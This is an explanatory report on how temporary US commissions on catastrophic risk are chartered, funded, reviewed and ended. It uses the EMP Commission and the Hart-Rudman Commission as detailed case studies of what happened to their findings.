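# Time-limited commissions on catastrophic risk and what happens to their findings

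## How temporary commissions are created and how they end

A temporary commission is a group that a government appoints to study a problem and give advice, and that closes after it reports. It has no power to carry out its own advice. In the United States, such commissions have become a common response to threats that no single department is responsible for. Congress has set up commissions on ballistic missiles, electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that can disable electrical equipment over a wide area), the attacks of 11 September 2001, weapons of mass destruction, cyberspace and, in 2018, artificial intelligence. The threat usually lasts longer than the commission, so what happens to the findings depends a good deal on rules that lawmakers wrote before the commission began its work.

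A statute, order or memorandum, called the charter, creates the commission and sets its task, membership, deadlines and end date. Congressional leaders, the president or agency heads then pick the members. The commission also needs funding, staff and offices, and anyone who will read classified papers must wait for a security clearance, which executive agencies grant after a background check. *Designing Congressional Commissions* (2022), a drafting guide from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, allows six months or more after enactment for this setup alone. After its first meeting, the commission holds hearings, conducts interviews, and drafts and issues a final report. Its legal mandate ends soon after the report, on a date or event called the sunset.

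A commission's charter can mention funds without supplying any. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2019) examined the charters of 153 commissions that Congress created between 1989 and 2018. Sixty-four authorized appropriations, 38 drew on funds Congress had provided for other purposes (usually an agency's budget), and 35 named no source. An authorization only permits funding, which a later appropriations act must provide. Taking money from an agency's budget may be quicker, but it can leave the commission dependent on an office it may have to criticize. Where figures exist, total spending per commission ranged from several hundred thousand dollars to over $13 million.

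### Who creates a commission, and who can end it

US law has no definition of a congressional commission, so any count rests on somebody's judgment. The newest catalogue, the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026), applies a five-part test: Congress establishes the body; it is temporary; it advises or commemorates; members of Congress appoint at least some of its members; and it reports to Congress. By that test Congress created 174 commissions from 1989 through 2025. Only two date from 2025 and two from the Congress of 2023–24, against nine in 2021–22. (The total takes in commemorative bodies, such as one for the centennial of Route 66, and the compilers warn that they may have missed some charters buried in long omnibus laws.)

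Presidents also create commissions, by executive order or memorandum, and agency heads create them to advise their own departments. These commissions typically report only to the president or the agency head, whereas congressional commissions report to Congress or to both Congress and the executive branch.

Who can end a commission depends largely on who created it. An executive order cannot terminate a commission that Congress established in statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023); shortening or extending its life takes another law. A presidential commission ends early if the president or a successor rescinds the order that created it. Committees that agencies set up at their own discretion have the least protection. The agency can decline to renew one, and a president can order agencies to cut many at once. A 1993 order told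 agencies to terminate a third of theirs, and a June 2019 order required them to terminate at least another third by the end of that September. President Biden revoked the 2019 order on his first day in office.

Creating a commission by statute stops a president from abolishing it by order, but doesn't make anyone appoint its members or release its money. A commission can therefore lapse, meaning that it goes for a period without a legal mandate, money or members although its work is unfinished. In one case Congress left the seats empty on purpose. A 2005 law provides for a Human Space Flight Independent Investigation Commission, whose members the president is to appoint within seven days of the loss of a crewed US government spacecraft or of anyone aboard. *Information Access for Congressional Advisory Commissions* (Straus and Wolanin, 2022) reports that no accident had triggered the appointments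 as of July 2022.

### What the charter usually contains

Nearly all congressional charters set a deadline for the final report, and about half set one for the first meeting. Reporting deadlines vary widely. A commission on the cost of higher education had less than six months, and one on antitrust law had three years or more. Charters have allowed from 15 days to 18 months for appointing members.

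The event from which a commission's deadline is counted can matter as much as the number of months allowed. For example, the Congressional Research Service reports that the law creating the Veterans' Disability Benefits Commission took effect on 24 November 2003. Officials had 60 days to appoint members, the commission had 30 days from the appointment of a majority to hold its first meeting, and its report was due 15 months after that meeting. On that schedule, the first meeting was due by late February 2004 and the report by late May 2005, eighteen months after enactment.

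If Congress had instead written "eighteen months after enactment" into the charter, the report would have had the same due date as long as appointments were prompt. If appointments ran six months late, the members would first meet in late August 2004. The actual clause would still give them 15 months, so the report would be due in late November 2005. With a deadline counted from enactment, the report would still be due in late May 2005, and the members would have nine months to do the same work.

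A fixed calendar deadline works like one counted from enactment, but it is harsher because delay in passing the law also reduces the time available. The commission on the structure of the Air Force had a deadline of 1 February 2014, set in a law that dates from January 2013. A fixed date is useful to legislators who need advice before a particular budget or decision, because they get it on a predictable day. A deadline counted from the first meeting looks safer for a body whose members need clearances before they can read anything useful, and the delays of the commission on electromagnetic pulse attack are relevant to this choice.

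Clauses on access to information tend to be broad but weak. A standard clause lets the commission obtain what it needs "directly from any Federal agency" and requires the agency head to comply, but usually provides no means of enforcement. Congress has sometimes used publicity instead. It required a commission on wartime contracting to notify the relevant committees when it could not get documents or testimony, and it required a commission on veterans' mental health treatment to report every 30 days on how well the Department of Veterans Affairs was cooperating.

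The stronger tool is the subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Straus and Wolanin found only 12 congressional commissions since 1989 with that power. These include the 9/11 Commission and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (a body on cyber defence), but not the commissions on electromagnetic pulse, weapons of mass destruction and artificial intelligence. Even a subpoena takes time to enforce, which is a problem for a commission that is about to expire. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created in 2009, first tried requests and public pressure on financial firms and turned to subpoenas when those failed. According to a study by the law professor Michael Perino, cited by Straus and Wolanin, this sequence let firms stall until the commission's time ran out.

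Reporting clauses name who is to receive the findings or act on them. Most commissions report to both Congress and the president. The Congressional Research Service observes that reporting to only one of them may make the other less likely to act. Some charters also require the commission to draft legislation to carry out its proposals, or allow dissenting members to add their views.

Most charters tie a commission's termination to enactment, the selection of members or delivery of the final report. The veterans' commission had 60 days between its report and its termination. That is enough time to pack the files and brief some committees, but federal budgets run on a yearly cycle, and a commission with 60 days left will rarely last to the end of one. Any handoff (the transfer of findings, records and unfinished tasks to those who are to act on them) has to happen between the report and termination,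 or without the commission.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Bodies that advise the executive branch face further rules under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which Congress passed in 1972 after a House committee found that advisory groups were multiplying without consistent rules or much public scrutiny. According to Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, the act generally covers a group that the president or an agency establishes or controls and that has at least one member from outside the federal government. In fiscal year 2023 it covered 1,021 committees. Statutes required 58 percent of them, and presidential directives accounted for 3 percent.

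The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not cover task forces made up entirely of federal officials, or subcommittees that report to a parent committee rather than directly to an official. Many congressional commissions also fall outside the act, either because they are not executive bodies or because Congress exempted them by name, as it did with the 2007 commission on weapons of mass destruction.

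A covered committee must file a charter before it can meet, and its members' points of view must be fairly balanced. The agency announces each meeting at least 15 days ahead in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. The public may attend unless one of ten legal exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, justifies closing the meeting. The committee must keep detailed minutes, which the chair certifies, but congressional auditors found in 2020 that some committees had broken the rules on minutes. A federal official must call or approve every meeting and attend it. On paper, this limits a committee's independence, because it cannot meet without the cooperation of the agency it advises.

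By default, a covered committee ends after two years unless its creator renews it. Congress can set a different lifespan by statute or waive the limit. Even then, the committee must refile its charter every two years. Any committee without an approved charter, including a standing body (one with no fixed end date), counts as "administratively inactive" and cannot do business.

### Records, security review and declassification

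The act requires a covered committee to open its records to public inspection, with exceptions, and a copy of any report it writes goes to the Library of Congress. Working files, such as interview notes, drafts and documents borrowed from agencies, are handled separately. When a federal commission closes, it ordinarily sends the files worth keeping to the National Archives.

How a commission's files become public depends on the branch of government it belonged to. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, applies to executive agencies but not to Congress. The files of an executive-branch commission are therefore open to requests in principle, although the public generally has to wait until five years after the president leaves office for any that count as presidential records. The files of a legislative-branch commission open on whatever terms the commission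 or Congress set.

Some charters state which branch of government a commission belongs to. When a charter doesn't, the Congressional Research Service explains, a commission with mostly presidential appointees may count as executive, and one with mostly congressional appointees as legislative. Lawmakers negotiating over who appoints members may therefore also be deciding, without realizing it, whether a historian can request the commission's interview notes twenty years later.

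Classified papers in those files must also be declassified, a procedure people often confuse with security review. In a security review, reviewers at the agencies concerned read a manuscript before publication, look for classified or otherwise protected information, and ask for cuts. Declassification changes the status of the information itself. An official with authority over the information decides that it no longer needs protection. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, that is normally the official who classified it, a successor or a supervisor. A commission's former chair can't declassify information, and an archivist can't do so alone.

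A commission report written from open sources may need security review even though it contains nothing to declassify. The review can take months, and if the mandate expires in the meantime, no commission remains to press for an answer. Declassification takes longer and may produce only a redacted version. Congress can reduce the problem in the charter. When it set up a commission on the intelligence agencies in 1994, it asked for a public report, unclassified as far as feasible, and a classified annex sent separately to the president and the intelligence committees. An annex keeps classified material from delaying the rest of the report, but it also lets a commission put its most specific findings where few people will read them.

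### Why recommendations do not bind

A commission's recommendations are only advice, and in most cases Congress has no duty to respond to them. Most commission members hold no elected office, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act leaves the final decision on a covered committee's advice to federal officials. Critics already call commissions undemocratic, and that criticism would be much harder to rebut if commissions could bind Congress.

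Congress occasionally gives a commission's recommendations legal force in advance. In five rounds between 1988 and 2005, it used commissions to choose military bases for closure. According to the Congressional Research Service, once the president approved a commission's list, it took effect automatically unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the whole list, so legislators could not save individual bases. In 2021 Congress ordered the secretary of defense to carry out a commission's plan for renaming military assets that commemorated the Confederacy. In both cases legislators agreed beforehand that there would be changes and let the commission choose them, but commissions on catastrophic risk rarely start from such an agreement.

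A duty to respond is milder. It legally requires the addressee to accept or reject a recommendation by a deadline and give reasons. Recommendations from some accident investigation boards carry this duty. The Federal Advisory Committee Act imposes a weaker requirement, under which the president must report to Congress with either proposals for action or reasons for inaction on a presidential committee's public recommendations. Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that no similar requirement applies to other committees under the act.

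Critics have long argued that legislators create commissions to avoid blame, taking credit for addressing a risky subject without taking a position on it. Where that was the motive, the commission served its purpose even if nobody acts on its report. The usual defence is that commissions supply expertise that Congress lacks and can work on problems that cut across its committees. Both accounts can be true of the same commission, which is one reason a count of adopted recommendations is, on its own, a poor measure of a commission's success.

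### Four questions for any commission

Four questions help in assessing a temporary commission. The first is whether its mandate lasted long enough, counting only the months left once appointments, money and clearances were in place, and including time after the report for a handoff. The second is whether the findings were published in a form specific enough to act on. The third is whether some office had the authority, budget and staff to do what the commission proposed. Congress as a whole can be the legal addressee, but when it does nothing, it is hard to say who in particular has failed. The fourth is whether anyone checked what was done. The Congressional Research Service lists the sections that commission statutes commonly include, from membership and powers to staff and funding, and none of them assigns anyone to find out, a few years later, what became of the recommendations.

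## The commission on electromagnetic pulse attack, 2000 to 2018

A nuclear weapon that explodes at high altitude sends out an electromagnetic pulse that reaches far beyond the blast. In 1962 a test 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific destroyed a commercial telecommunications system in Hawaii, 1,400 kilometres away, according to Government Executive's *Commission finds U.S. vulnerable to electromagnetic pulse attack* (2008). The pulse has three parts. E1 arises when gamma rays from the explosion strike air molecules. It peaks within a few nanoseconds and can disrupt or destroy electronics of almost any size. E2 resembles lightning. E3 comes last, as the fireball and the heated upper atmosphere distort the Earth's magnetic field. It drives currents of hundreds or thousands of amperes through power lines and other long conductors, and these currents can overheat the large transformers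 that a power grid depends on. Solar storms produce an effect much like E3 but no E1, so protection against solar storms does not protect against an attack.

### The charter and the first two rounds

Congress created the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States from Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack on 30 October 2000, through Title XIV of that year's National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US defence policy. Representative Roscoe Bartlett of Maryland wrote the provision, according to the Heritage Foundation's *America's Vulnerability to a Different Nuclear Threat*, published while the bill was before the Senate. The commission's chairman, a former White House science adviser, writes in *Chairman's Report* (Graham, 2017) that the final push to create the commission came in April 1999, when senior members of the Russian parliament raised a "hypothetical" pulse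 attack on the United States with a congressional delegation in Vienna.

The charter required the commission to assess the threat from any hostile state or group that could acquire nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles within 15 years, the vulnerability of military "and especially civilian" systems, the country's ability to repair the damage, and the feasibility and cost of hardening equipment (building or shielding it to survive a pulse). The commission also had to recommend protective steps. The concern with civilian infrastructure was "a matter of emergency preparedness", which is not mainly the Defense Department's responsibility.

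The commission depended heavily on the Defense Department. Under its charter as last amended, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Defense Against Weapons of Mass Destruction* chapter, the secretary of defense names the chair, fills vacancies, supplies support services and pays for the work from the department's operating budget. The nine members are unpaid private citizens with expertise in electromagnetic pulse, and all must hold security clearances. Their final report goes to Congress, but the charter does not require Congress or any department to respond.

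The first report was due in early 2002, according to Microwave News' *Congress Urges Prompt Attention to EMP* (2004), but the House Armed Services Committee released the findings more than two years later, in July 2004. The public received an executive summary. In a June 2005 House speech, printed in the Congressional Record, a member held up that summary and said the report itself was "very thick" and had a big classified addendum.

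Congress re-established the commission on 6 January 2006 with the same membership. The 2006 laws appear to have set a reporting deadline of 30 September 2007, which passed without a final report. Four months later, in a law of 28 January 2008, Congress moved the deadline to 30 November 2008. Missing the deadline had no legal effect, because the charter attaches no consequence to lateness and ends the commission 30 days after it submits its report. The commission dates its second round to 2007 and 2008, so it seems to have done little for much of 2006.

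This second round gave Congress the public report that later arguments mostly refer to, the EMP Commission's *Critical National Infrastructures* (April 2008). It covers the power grid, telecommunications, banking, fuel, transport, food, water, emergency services, satellites and government, and by Graham's count it contains more than 100 recommendations. The commission also estimated that the most urgent work, protecting critical parts of the national grid, would cost about $2 billion.

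The commission then ceased to exist for almost seven years. When Congress revived it on 25 November 2015, the drafters seem to have worked from an outdated copy of the charter. They replaced the date "September 30, 2007", which Congress had already replaced in 2008, and they cited section 1409 of the charter as "1049". The editors of the code made the changes anyway, in line with "the probable intent of Congress". The errors did not harm the commission, but they suggest that nobody in Congress had been keeping track of the charter while the commission was gone.

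### The last round, by date

The new law set a fixed deadline of 30 June 2017, about 19 months after enactment. The main source for those months is the commission's own account, in the preface to *Assessing the Threat from Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (2017). Congress funded the work on 18 December 2015, but the members did not meet until January 2017. The commission blames the Defense Department, which it says was slow throughout 2016 to provide money, help with clearances and contractor support. The commission last met on 8 and 9 June 2017.

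| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Re-establishment to first meeting | 25 November 2015 to January 2017 | 13 months |
| First meeting to reporting deadline | January to 30 June 2017 | 6 months |
| Finished text to first publication | July 2017 to 8 May 2018 | 10 months |
| Finished text to last unclassified publication | July 2017 to 21 January 2019 | 18 months |

The commission therefore spent about two-thirds of its mandate waiting to meet. The statute confirms the start date and the deadline. It also makes the complaint about money easier to believe, because it requires the secretary of defense to "promptly disburse" whatever funds the chairman certifies as necessary but sets no time limit or penalty. The commission's account doesn't say how much of the 13 months was due to money, clearances or contractors, or how much preparation the members did before they met. The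 Defense Department's security office cleared the preface for publication, but that doesn't mean the department agreed with it.

If the nineteen months had been counted from the first meeting, in January 2017, the commission would have had until August 2018 to finish its work. As it was, the commission wrote that it "could not adequately complete the full scope" of what Congress had asked for. It added that the department gave it only limited support after June 2017, although money to continue was available.

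Accounts differ on when the commission ended. The commission says its mandate terminated at the end of June 2017. Mabee (2017), a grid-security campaigner, gives 30 September 2017 in *EMP Commission Reports, Testimony and Articles*. The charter ends the commission 30 days after the final report goes to Congress, so a report submitted on the deadline would have ended it on 30 July. The 2017 reports are dated July, and one supporting study is dated 28 July, which suggests the commission ended in August or later. It isn't clear whether handing the reports to the Defense Department for review counted as submitting them to Congress.

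The commission's working mandate probably ended on 30 June, the date the commission itself treated as the end. It probably closed in practice on 30 September, the last day of the federal fiscal year, because the department's yearly budget funded it. Congress did not repeal the charter until 12 December 2017, according to notes to the U.S. Code's *Findings* section. In August 2018 Congress passed a technical correction to the repeal and backdated it to December. The law that repealed the charter also provided for a new commission on the subject, but the Department of Homeland Security does not mention one in its 2020 account of federal work on electromagnetic pulse.

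The 2015 law had also narrowed the task. In the original charter, Congress emphasized civilian systems. In the new one, it asked about military systems that depend on electricity and how to protect them. Most of the commission's six recommendations in 2017 still concern civilian infrastructure and how the government organizes to protect it. The commission could defend this because military bases run on commercial power, but much of the report addressed the question Congress had asked in 2000.

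### Security review and publication

The Defense Department's Office of Prepublication and Security Review cleared the executive report for open publication on 9 April 2018. That date, printed in the report, is the firmest evidence available on how long the review took. Most of the other evidence about the review comes from people who wanted the reports published. Peter Vincent Pry, the commission's chief of staff, wrote in *Incompetency on EMP endangers America*, published in The Hill, that the commission had produced 14 reports, that ten were unclassified, and that the review of the seven still unpublished should have ended in December 2017. He blamed "Obama-era holdovers" in the department. The last reports came out two years into the Trump administration, so holdovers are unlikely to explain all of the delay.

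The unclassified reports came out in batches. *Three New EMP Commission Reports Released* (2018), from the campaign website Secure the Grid, dates the first batch to 8 May 2018. That batch contained the executive report, a recommended E3 standard for civilian use and a study of long blackouts after storms. Three more reports followed in June, on solar-storm standards and on which infrastructure to protect first. Secure the Grid's *More New EMP Commission Reports Released* (2018) says they had spent 11 months "gathering dust" at the department. Reviewers cleared an amended version of Graham's separate chairman's report on 27 July.

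The last three reports, on attack scenarios, motives and foreign views, appeared on 21 January 2019, according to Secure the Grid's *Final Three Unclassified EMP Commission Reports Released* (2019). A note in them gives a clearance date of 16 July 2018, six months earlier. The campaigners call that note disingenuous and say the department was still fighting publication. By July 2018 the commission had no office, staff or website of its own, and nobody had the job of publishing what the reviewers had cleared, which could also explain the delay.

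The campaigners also write of waiting for the department to "declassify" the reports. As far as the printed notices show, the commission wrote the reports as unclassified texts, and they then went through a security review. In two places in Graham's report, the words "deleted text", repeated over several lines, replace sentences that were removed. One deletion comes just before a proposal to intercept two satellites if they carry nuclear weapons, and the other follows a recommendation for missile interceptors along the Gulf of Mexico. The review left in much that a censor might be expected to remove, including Graham's advice to develop nuclear weapons with an enhanced pulse.

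By Pry's figures, four of the reports were presumably classified. One seems to be a critique of a 2014 assessment by the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, a US intelligence body. The commission called the assessment "factually erroneous and analytically unsound", and its sixth recommendation asked the director of national intelligence to send the critique to everyone who had received the assessment. Outsiders can't check whether this happened.

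The commission's website was down by 28 October 2017, when Mabee began posting copies of its reports on his own. The site had been the one place where a reader could find everything, and it went down before the 2017 reports were public. For a few months, people looking for the findings had to rely on campaigners and former commissioners, and some of the copies appeared beside appeals for donations. The loss was limited, because the 2008 report remained in the Government Publishing Office's permanent online archive, which Mabee links to, and the Defense Department's technical library holds both earlier reports.

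For 2016 to 2019, the public record contains little from the Defense Department beyond clearance dates, so its explanation is hard to find. The review may have been slow for innocent reasons, such as ten reports arriving at once on a subject where the department classifies much of its data. The commission was also difficult to work with. Graham's report, which the department's reviewers had to clear, accuses the department of being "derelict in its duties". The commission got its money, clearances and permission to publish from the department it was criticizing, but none of this shows that anyone delayed the reports on purpose.

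The physics of nuclear explosions had not changed since 1962, so the findings could still be valid after an 18-month wait. Findings about AI systems would probably be out of date after that long.

### Who inherited the findings

Congress wrote the commission's charter in 2000, before the Department of Homeland Security existed. It created the department in November 2002. The secretary of homeland security then took over the functions of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which led federal emergency preparedness, and with them the civilian half of the commission's subject. The commission had not yet reported, so there were no findings to hand over. The charter did not mention the department until January 2006 at the earliest, when Congress first amended it. The clause Congress eventually added tells the commission and the secretary to "jointly ensure" that their work on attacks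 against the electricity system is coordinated. This requires some contact while the commission exists, but it does not require the secretary to do anything with the report.

According to the EMP Commission, a 2011 study by JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Defense Department, found the federal response "poorly organized", with "no one" in charge. The commission also reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found in 2015 and 2016 that Homeland Security and the Department of Energy had no coordinated approach with industry to managing the risk. The commission reproduces a status table, based on the auditors' March 2016 report, that has the word "None" beside each of seven measures the commission had recommended for the grid. These include more emergency power supplies, protection for large generators and transmission equipment, and the ability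 to split the grid into self-sufficient islands.

That table should be read with care. The title of the auditors' report says that federal agencies had "taken actions" on electromagnetic risks, and the commission concedes that agencies had drafted standards and guidelines and completed research. Pry called the title "highly misleading" and attributed the report to "the Obama administration's" Government Accountability Office, although the office works for Congress. The two descriptions are compatible, because agencies had done this work without advancing any of the seven measures. Pry's own list has only six measures.

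The commission's main request in 2017 was for an "Executive Agent", a single official with the authority, accountability and resources to protect national infrastructure from electromagnetic pulse. Graham wanted a cabinet secretary. (The commission also asked for another commission, a joint presidential and congressional one, and offered the old Atomic Energy Commission as a model. It described that body as an adviser, but the Atomic Energy Commission ran the nuclear weapons programme and licensed reactors, which is probably why it got things done.)

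President Trump signed Executive Order 13865, on national resilience to electromagnetic pulses, on 26 March 2019. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Program Status Report* (2020), the order requires the department to identify the infrastructure and functions at greatest risk, rank the systems they depend on, assess the risk every four years and plan tests of vulnerable equipment. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) leads this work within the department. FEMA handles emergency planning and warning systems, and the Department of Energy is the main partner for the grid.

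The department's own status report, from August 2020, describes more preparatory work than actual protection. CISA had published a list of nationally critical functions a month after the order and had started a working group on resilient power with over 80 members. A pilot project in San Antonio aimed to show how a whole region could withstand a pulse, and FEMA had built hardened facilities for emergency broadcasting. But the models for ranking systems had taken "longer than initially envisioned", the first four-yearly risk assessment was still in development, and tests of critical components would go ahead "as funding becomes available". Nearly 17 months after the order, the department was still evaluating whether it needed an office to manage the programme. The order had put someone in charge of the problem, but hardly in the way the commission had asked for. The department could advise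 private companies on what to buy and build a case for the investment, but nothing in the report suggests that it could make them spend the money.

Federal law now supports part of the work. The U.S. Code in force on 1 March 2026, more than eight years after the commission closed, provides for a homeland security research programme on electromagnetic pulse and solar storms. The programme must determine which critical utilities are at risk and evaluate technologies that would address the findings of experts, "including those of the Commission". The same provision calls for a review of whether operators could rapidly isolate parts of the grid, which is close to the islanding measure in the auditors' table. The department must evaluate technologies, but it doesn't have to act on the commission's recommendations. We also can't tell from the law how much of the work anyone is doing.

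### The dispute over the findings

The clearest disagreement with the commission concerns the peak strength of the E3 field over the continental United States. A utility needs to know this before it can choose protective equipment or justify charging customers for it. The Defense Department's figures are classified, so the commission's experts began with magnetic measurements that Soviet scientists had made during two high-altitude nuclear tests in 1962. They used these and the known conductivity of the ground to calculate the electric field, then corrected for the fact that the instruments had not stood where the field was strongest. This gave 66 volts per kilometre at the latitude of the tests. The field strengthens towards the magnetic equator, so the same method gives 85 volts per kilometre in the southern United States, 102 near Hawaii and 38 in Alaska.

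The Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry funds, published its own study on 30 April 2019. It used a peak of about 35 volts per kilometre, 41 percent of the commission's figure, taken from a model by Los Alamos National Laboratory. These details come from a critique in OTH Journal by participants in the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of military, government, academic and industry specialists. The participants want the government to rely on the commission's reports rather than the institute's study, although they also report results that support the other side of the dispute.

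The institute estimated that a pulse might damage or disrupt protective relays, which disconnect a line before a fault destroys equipment, at about 5 percent of the ends of transmission lines, or 15 percent in a stronger case. It expected regional failures that would affect perhaps tens of millions of people and about 40 percent as much load as the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, which cut off more than 70,000 megawatts. The commission had warned of a nationwide blackout lasting a year or more and the death of "a large fraction" of the population.

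Some of the gap comes from different tests. The commission found that relays malfunctioned when testers injected 3 to 5 kilovolts, while the institute found that they malfunctioned only at between 15 and 80 kilovolts. The critics praise the institute for doing the tests but note that it did not disclose which makes and models it used, so outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancy. They also object that the study covers transmission but leaves out power stations and local distribution.

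More of the gap comes from assumptions about the attacker. According to the critics, the institute assumed a single weapon, exploding 200 kilometres up for the E1 calculation and up to 400 for E3. They say that E1 is strongest from a burst at about 75 kilometres and E3 from one at about 150, and that the choice of height alone cut the peak E1 field by around 65 percent. More measurements of relays wouldn't settle whether to plan for the most damaging attack a competent enemy could mount or for a more ordinary one, because that depends partly on how much money to spend on an unlikely event. The institute took its scenarios from the Department of Energy's national laboratories, so the dispute isn't simply between industry and government, and the 2014 intelligence assessment suggests that there was disagreement inside the government too.

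The commission's advocates sometimes weakened their own case. Pry wrote that federal regulators had approved a standard for E3 of only 8 volts per kilometre, but a passage he quotes a few lines later shows that the standard covers solar storms. Graham cited an estimate that a catastrophic solar storm has a 12 percent chance of striking in any decade, and concluded that one is virtually guaranteed within his readers' grandchildren's lifetimes. At that rate, the chance over eighty years is about 64 percent. The executive report's footnotes include an estimate as low as 3 percent a decade, or about 22 percent over eighty years. Even that risk would justify a good deal of spending on the grid, but a sceptical engineer who checks Pry's or Graham's claim may well stop trusting the advocates' other claims.

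The commission argued that protection could start immediately, "without the need for lengthy additional research", and accused the Department of Energy and the institute of using research to delay. But in the same report it also called for more research. It described a military test programme from 1992 to 1995 in which experts predicted which systems would fail under a pulse and did no better than chance. It sensibly concluded that large transformers should be tested until they fail, to find out which types need protection at all. These positions are compatible if some equipment plainly needs shielding now and other equipment needs testing first, but the commission didn't divide its recommendations that way.

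### Disagreement, lapses and missing authority

Graham blames much of the inaction on studies he considers misleading. The timing only partly supports him. The reports he complains of came from the industry in 2012, the intelligence committee in 2014 and the research institute in 2016, so they can't explain why the seven grid measures made no progress between 2008 and 2012, when the commission's public report had little competition. The delays of 2016 to 2018 can't explain the inaction either, because they came after the auditors had already found that nothing had happened. The commission's absence between 2008 and 2015 is a better explanation. During those years there was no commission to reply to hostile studies or ask agencies what they had done, and Graham says Congress brought it back partly to answer such studies.

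A comparison with the armed forces suggests that control over the equipment and the budget mattered more. The Defense Department has hardened critical military systems against electromagnetic pulse for more than 50 years, and the physics is the same for civilian systems. The department had access to better data than the utilities, which must have made the decision easier, but it also owned the equipment, had a budget for it and could order the work. Nobody was in that position for the civilian grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the grid's reliability, can require the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to propose a standard. The corporation is a private non-profit whose members, largely from the power industry, vote on standards. The regulator can reject a proposed standard and wait for another, but it can't rewrite one itself. In February 2017 the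 corporation's chief executive told a House subcommittee that he opposed giving the regulator more power.

Under that arrangement, a scientific disagreement has much more effect than it would elsewhere. An official who can order protection has to choose which estimate to believe, and may choose the cautious one, whereas an industry that largely writes its own standards can wait for the experts to agree and has a financial reason to prefer the lower figure. The regulator adopted standards for solar storms, where the industry had made a proposal, but none for a nuclear pulse. The disagreement therefore explains a good part of the inaction after 2012, but mainly because no official had the power to act despite it.

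The delays did harm in one case, by holding back an unclassified E3 figure. Utilities and equipment makers had said that they couldn't design protection or justify its cost without such a figure from a credible source. The commission produced one in July 2017, but it wasn't published for another ten months. The critics fault the research institute for ignoring this figure in its own study, which had been under way since 2016. The institute could have used the figure in the study's final year, but during the first part of the project it was either unfinished or under security review at the Defense Department.

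## The Hart-Rudman Commission and the homeland security agency it proposed

On 31 January 2001, the Hart-Rudman Commission, co-chaired by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, warned that an attack on Americans at home was likely within 25 years. It proposed a National Homeland Security Agency to prepare for one. The commission's main warning came true less than eight months later, on 11 September, when the government had still done almost nothing with the proposal. Fourteen months after the attacks, Congress created a Department of Homeland Security that contained most of the agencies the commission had wanted to include. No disaster has similarly revived the findings of the EMP Commission, which dates from the same period, because nobody has attacked the United States with an electromagnetic pulse.

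### A Defense Department charter in three phases

The Hart-Rudman Commission was officially named the U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century. President Bill Clinton and House Speaker Newt Gingrich agreed in 1998 that the country needed a broad review of its security, according to *Alarms Unheeded*, an account by the Annenberg Public Policy Center written for the 13th anniversary of the commission's final report. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives later said that Congress had mandated the commission, but Secretary of Defense William Cohen issued its charter. The charter required the commission to send him every report and required him to send copies to Congress.

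The commission's charter, reprinted in its final report, *Road Map for National Security* (2001), divided the work into three phases. The commission had to describe the world of the early 21st century by 15 September 1999, propose a strategy for that world by 14 April 2000, and by 16 February 2001 recommend changes to the institutions that would carry out the strategy. The reports had to be unclassified, with classified annexes if necessary. The Defense Department would pay up to $10.44 million and speed up security clearances. The commission had seven Democrats and seven Republicans, and it published its first report on the day it was due and its last one two weeks early.

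The original charter required the commission to close within 30 days of its final report. An amendment in October 2000 moved the closing date to 31 July 2001, which left six months for promoting the findings. That was a long time for such a body, and it ended six weeks before the September 11 attacks.

The phases built on one another. In 1999 the commission concluded that "Americans will likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers." In 2000 it made deterring and responding to such attacks a priority of its strategy, and in 2001 it proposed the agency. Only seven of its 50 final recommendations concerned homeland security. The others covered science and education, the State and Defense Departments, government personnel and Congress itself. In an appendix, the commission printed recommendations that needed action by Congress in red, those that needed an executive order in blue, and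 those that needed only a department head or the congressional leadership in green.

### Why no existing agency could adopt the proposal

The commission wanted to build the new agency on the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and its ten regional offices. The Customs Service, the Border Patrol and the Coast Guard would move in but remain distinct organisations. Several small offices for cyber security and for training local emergency services, mostly from the Commerce Department and the FBI, would also move in. The agency's director would have cabinet rank and require Senate confirmation. The director would plan and coordinate homeland security across the government but rely mainly on other departments to carry out the plans.

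The Coast Guard was part of the Transportation Department, Customs of the Treasury, and the Border Patrol of the Justice Department. Hart later told senators that each was there for historical reasons; Customs, for instance, had begun by collecting revenue. In the commission's view, each was now "far from the mainstream of its parent department's agenda" and got little attention from senior officials. FEMA was the obvious candidate to lead, but it couldn't take ships and officers from three cabinet departments. Each department could have offered to give up its own agency, but none could bring the agencies together. The secretary of defense, the report's legal recipient, could act on its recommendations about the Pentagon but had no control over the border agencies.

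That left the president and Congress, where nearly two dozen committees and subcommittees dealt with counterterrorism and information security. In its last recommendation, the commission asked the president to create some mechanism for carrying out the others, and it offered several models, from a special adviser to a joint commission of the executive and Congress. It argued that the president and his advisers would be too busy with immediate problems to see reform through, but they would also have had to set up the mechanism.

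### From the report to the attacks

The commission timed its final report for a new administration, releasing it eleven days after President George W. Bush's inauguration. The officials who received it had not asked for it. Clinton and Cohen had left office, and Gingrich, no longer speaker, was now a member of the commission. The commission reported first to Cohen and then to his successor, Donald Rumsfeld, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hart-Rudman Calls for Homeland Defense*.

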